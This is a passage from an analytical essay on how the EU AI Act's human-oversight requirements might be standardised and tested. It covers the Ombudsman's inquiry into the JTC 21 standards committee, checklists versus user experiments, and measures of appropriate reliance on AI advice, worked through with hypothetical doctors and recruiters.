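After the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory complained about how these standards are made, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) reported. According to the Ombudsman, the watchdog alleged that CEN and CENELEC publish neither the names of JTC 21's members nor the interests they represent, that the minutes are secret, and that big technology companies dominate. Euronews (2025) reported that the watchdog had earlier found that company representatives made up 56% of the experts on national AI standards bodies in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands.

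The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission has taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, and is working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made several suggestions. Her office announced the outcome two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

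Outsiders can follow the drafting only in part. All ongoing projects are confidential, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) advises readers who want details to ask their national standards body. The draft on risk management went to the Commission before the public enquiry, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026).

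This matters more because the committee's questions are not only technical. For example, it might have to decide whether a hiring program is acceptable if recruiters miss four in ten of its errors. The answer depends on how many people like Jamal it is acceptable to deny an interview so that a supermarket can fill its posts faster. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the AI Act effectively leaves political decisions like this to standards bodies.

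The committee may also avoid the question by regulating procedure. According to Euronews, its chair at the time, Sebastian Hallensleben, said that standards bodies tend to focus more on processes than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. A company could follow every prescribed step and still sell a biased system.

### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places possible tests on a scale from simple checklists to experiments with users. A psychologist, a specialist at Germany's federal cybersecurity office and an AI researcher wrote the paper.

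A checklist turns Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick, such as whether the overseer is aware of her tendency to trust the system too much, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, and companies already know the method from other audits. But an auditor could tick all three items for Ida, and she could still confirm every rejection. It is also unclear where the list should end, since it could go on to specify the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, in ever more detail.

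In an experiment, overseers would monitor a system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, stepped in when necessary and overruled the decisions they should have. A provider could also compare two screens and keep the one that worked better. Such experiments would provide evidence about what people do, but they're expensive. The provider needs people who know how to design and interpret them, and one study may not be enough, because a result from a hospital may not hold in a personnel office. Langer and colleagues also ask how often a provider should repeat the test, for instance after an update or a change of staff.

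They suggest combining the two and running an experiment when a checklist doesn't give a clear result. That trigger seems too weak, because a checklist can give a clear but wrong result, as Ida's three ticks do. A better trigger would be the harm a system can do, or a warning sign in its logs, such as 180 rejections in six minutes.

Their warning about vague standards is more convincing. Without something concrete to test, a small company can't know whether it complies and may decide not to use AI at all. A less scrupulous company could defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. A good measure of reliance would help with both problems by providing such a test.

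### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2023, in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. A user first decides alone, then sees the AI's advice and decides again. The researchers calculate two shares from this:

- Among the cases where the user was wrong at first and the advice was right, how often did she switch to the advice?
- Among the cases where the user was right at first and the advice was wrong, how often did she keep her own answer?

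Suppose Selma, a junior doctor, examines 100 wrist X-rays. She decides whether each one shows a broken bone before she sees the X-ray program's answer.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selma right at first | 50 | 12 | 62 |
| Selma wrong at first | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

In 58 cases Selma and the program agree, so she has no reason to change her mind. We can learn how she treats advice only from the other 42. In 30 of these the program is right and her first answer is wrong, and she switches in 24, a share of 0.80. In the remaining 12 her first answer is right and the program is wrong, and she keeps her answer in 5, a share of 0.42. Including the 50 cases where both are right from the start, she ends up with 50 + 24 + 5 = 79 right answers.

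The next table compares her with three other doctors who gave the same first answers.

| Doctor | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selma | 0.80 | 0.42 | 79 |
| Always follows the program | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 |
| Never follows it | 0.00 | 1.00 | 62 |
| Relies on it perfectly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 92 |

With the program, Selma gets 17 more cases right than she would alone, but slightly fewer than a doctor like Anna, who accepts everything. Even with perfect reliance, Selma would get only 92 cases right, because she and the program make the same mistake in the other 8.

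The two shares distinguish Selma from Anna much better than accuracy alone would, and they help identify what to change. Selma is already fairly good at accepting corrections, so a screen that helped her recognise the program's errors would gain her up to 7 cases, while one that made the program more persuasive could gain her at most 6. With a more persuasive program, she would probably also lose some of the 5 cases in which she now rightly keeps her own answer.

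### Why a test needs planted errors

Selma's 0.42 comes from only 12 cases, and chance could easily have produced a different figure. The 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably consistent with the result, runs from about 0.19 to 0.68, so Selma may resist wrong advice anywhere from about one time in five to two times in three. If a rule demanded at least 0.50, we couldn't tell from this test whether she met it. The figure of 0.80 is more certain because it comes from 30 cases, but its interval still runs from about 0.63 to 0.90.

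If the tester had 100 cases of the second kind and the share stayed the same, the interval would narrow to between 0.33 and 0.52. The tester would need more than 800 X-rays from ordinary work to collect that many cases. If the program were wrong only once in 100 cases, and Selma could still spot 60% of its errors unaided, the tester would need almost 17,000 X-rays.

So the tester has to plant errors. About 170 wrong outputs would yield 100 cases where Selma's first answer is right. The tester could split them among 20 doctors, eight or nine each, but the interval would then be somewhat wider because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar. The test must also include plenty of right outputs, so that a doctor like Boris doesn't pass as a good overseer.

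The planted errors have to resemble the program's real ones. If the tester reverses answers at random, the program will label an obviously snapped bone healthy, and any doctor will notice. The real program may mostly fail on the growth plates in children's wrists, where a doctor could easily make the same mistake. Planting too many errors is also a problem, because doctors who notice that the program is often wrong will check more carefully than they do at work.

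The method can also make a product look better than it is. Selma has to commit to an answer before she sees the advice, and Buçinca and colleagues found that this makes people less likely to follow wrong advice. If the program normally shows its answer at once, doctors will be more careful in the test than in practice. The tester could instead give the advice immediately to half of the doctors and withhold it from the rest. That would show how the advice changes average results, but not which doctor changed her mind in which case.

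### The case for a legal requirement

The wording of the Act offers some support for making calibrated reliance a legal requirement. Article 13 requires that deployers be able to use a system's output "appropriately", and Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively". Both words describe results, and a warning, a stop button and an override don't guarantee those results.

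Articles 13 and 14 don't support Schemmer's two measures equally. Article 14 is about preventing harm, which fits the share of wrong advice that people resist. The share of good advice they accept is closer to Article 13, since a doctor who always ignores an accurate program is hardly using it appropriately. But Article 13 concerns what deployers can do with the information they get, so a duty to make doctors accept good advice would be hard to derive from it.

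Regulators also have experience judging products by how people use them, as the FDA's guidance on testing medical devices shows. A manual that explains how to enter a weekly dose isn't enough to show that a dosing device is safe. A hiring program can't injure anyone in the same way, but EU legislators classed it as high-risk because its mistakes can also do lasting harm.

A test of reliance would also protect overseers. Green warned that agencies and vendors can blame them when an algorithm causes harm. If a provider's own trial shows that most recruiters miss a certain error, Ida's employer can't reasonably treat missing it as her personal failure.

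### The case against

Hiring decisions have no agreed right answer. If two experienced recruiters disagree about Jamal, nobody can say whether Ida relied on the program appropriately. Langer and colleagues raise the same problem for fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

A tester can get around part of this by planting factual errors and counting how many recruiters notice them. If the program reads Jamal's eleven years in the shop as eleven months, its score rests on a mistake, whatever anyone thinks of his chances. This method covers only errors of fact. If the program reads every CV correctly but undervalues work abroad, recruiters would have to agree on how much that work is worth before the tester could call the score wrong.

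The second objection is that a user could meet fixed thresholds for reliance and still do no better than the program alone. Suppose a rule required users to switch to right advice at least 80% of the time and to resist wrong advice at least 50% of the time. If Selma had held firm in one more case, she would have met both thresholds and got 80 cases right, the same number as by following the program blindly. With a more accurate program, she could meet both and do worse than the program. Suppose it was right in 94 cases, could correct her in 35 and could mislead her in 4. If she exactly met both thresholds, she would get 89 cases right, 5 fewer than the program alone.

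A threshold can even favour the worse program. Suppose the maker of Selma's program fixes the 5 errors she caught and nothing else changes. The program is now right in 85 cases instead of 80. Selma still gets 79 right, but the program could now mislead her in only 7 cases, and she resists in none of them. Her share drops from 0.42 to zero because the program improved, so a rule requiring at least 0.40 would allow the old version and ban the new one.

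Third, the provider has a duty but doesn't control the workplace, a mismatch that Laux and Ruschemeier also criticise. A provider can reasonably answer for a trial under stated conditions, such as 20 applications an hour, but not for an office where recruiters review 100. That is a good reason to limit the provider's duty to the design and make the deployer keep to the trial's conditions, but not to do without a test.

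The last objection is to measuring trust instead of reliance. Companies would prefer to measure trust because a questionnaire is much cheaper than an experiment. Suppose doctors using the X-ray program rate their trust in it at 4 out of 7, and the rating rises to 6 after the maker adds a friendly sentence of explanation to each answer. The maker would have met a target for trust, even if the doctors still got 79 cases right and patients were no better off.

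Even a target for calibrated trust would fail, because David would have met it while getting only 68 answers right. Any measurable legal requirement here should concern reliance.

### To inform, to test or to reach a threshold

These objections apply more strongly to some duties than to others. A law could require providers to inform users about a system's limits, to test how people use it and report the results, or to prove that users' reliance meets a set level of calibration.

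| | Inform | Test and report | Reach a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider does | Explains the system's limits and warns of automation bias | Observes users with right and wrong outputs and publishes what happened | Shows that users reach a set level |
| What an authority checks | The instructions and the screen | Whether the test was sound and whether it gives the same result again | Whether the result is high enough |
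| Main cost | Writing and updating documents | A trial for each major version | A larger trial, and redesign or withdrawal after a failure |
| How it can go wrong | Users read the warning and carry on as before | The provider chooses easy errors, or buyers ignore the report | The limit rewards the wrong product |

The articles of the AI Act come closest to the first duty, the duty to inform. An authority can enforce it without much argument, and some information is useful. Ida knew which 25 applications to reread because the instructions had a line about qualifications from outside the EU. But a general warning about automation bias counts equally under this duty, although it is unlikely to change what she does.

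Under the second duty, the provider of her program might have to publish something like this:

> We asked 30 recruiters to review 40 applications each in two hours. In 6 of the 40, the program had misread the CV. Across all 30 recruiters, they noticed 70 of the 180 errors (39%) and overruled 41 of the other 1,020 scores (4%). We then showed another 30 recruiters the relevant passage of the CV next to the score. They noticed 115 of 180 errors (64%) and overruled about as many of the other scores as the first group.

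This report is useful even if nobody decides whether 39% is good enough. The supermarket can see that recruiters using the ordinary screen miss most misread CVs, so it can ask for the other screen. It can also compare the program with a competitor's. An authority can repeat the trial with its own recruiters, and a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask why the supermarket bought the cheaper screen.

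The 60 recruiters would need 120 hours in total, plus the time of someone who knows how to design such a trial. That isn't much for a program that hundreds of companies will use. It would be a serious burden for a small firm that changes its model every month, so the duty would have to depend on how much a change affects what users see or how often the program makes mistakes.

A provider could also run five trials and publish only the best. It could prevent this by registering its plan beforehand, including the number of recruiters and the kinds of errors. Hinns and colleagues suggested a similar remedy for cherry-picked explanations. A more serious weakness is that a company could report a terrible result and keep selling the program. Buyers may not care, because applicants are the ones who suffer from missed errors. An authority would then have to argue from the report that the system breaches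 Article 14, though the report would at least be better evidence than a checklist.

The standard could have the same weakness. If clause 5.5.2 ends up requiring a test but no particular result, a provider could claim the benefit of the standard after a trial in which recruiters noticed almost nothing. Even without a fixed pass mark, the standard would be better if it required the provider to change the design and test again after a poor result.

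A threshold would give a clear answer, but it is hard to choose what to measure. Requiring users to reject a minimum share of wrong advice can penalize a provider for fixing obvious errors, because the remaining errors are harder to catch. A threshold for overall accuracy avoids that problem but can discourage oversight. If the law required doctors using the program to do at least as well as the program alone, Selma's hospital would miss the target by one case. The easiest way to reach it would be to tell her to accept every answer, which would get her 80 right but leave nobody overseeing the program.

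A requirement that people do better with a system than without it is easier to defend. Selma would pass, with 79 using the system and 62 without it. But a system that helps people on average can still lead them into errors they wouldn't have made alone, as it does in 7 of Selma's cases, so this requirement is a poor measure of oversight.

The most promising version of the test would use the same planted errors for every product in a sector. For hiring programs, these might include CVs with misread dates, swapped applicants and missing pages. A provider would have to show that recruiters using its interface notice a minimum share of the errors and leave most correct scores unchanged. Because the errors wouldn't depend on the program's own mistakes, improving the model wouldn't lower the provider's test result. Someone would still have to choose the minimum and keep replacing the errors so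 that providers couldn't design their interfaces around them. X-ray programs would need a different set of errors, made by people who know how bones break and where such programs fail.
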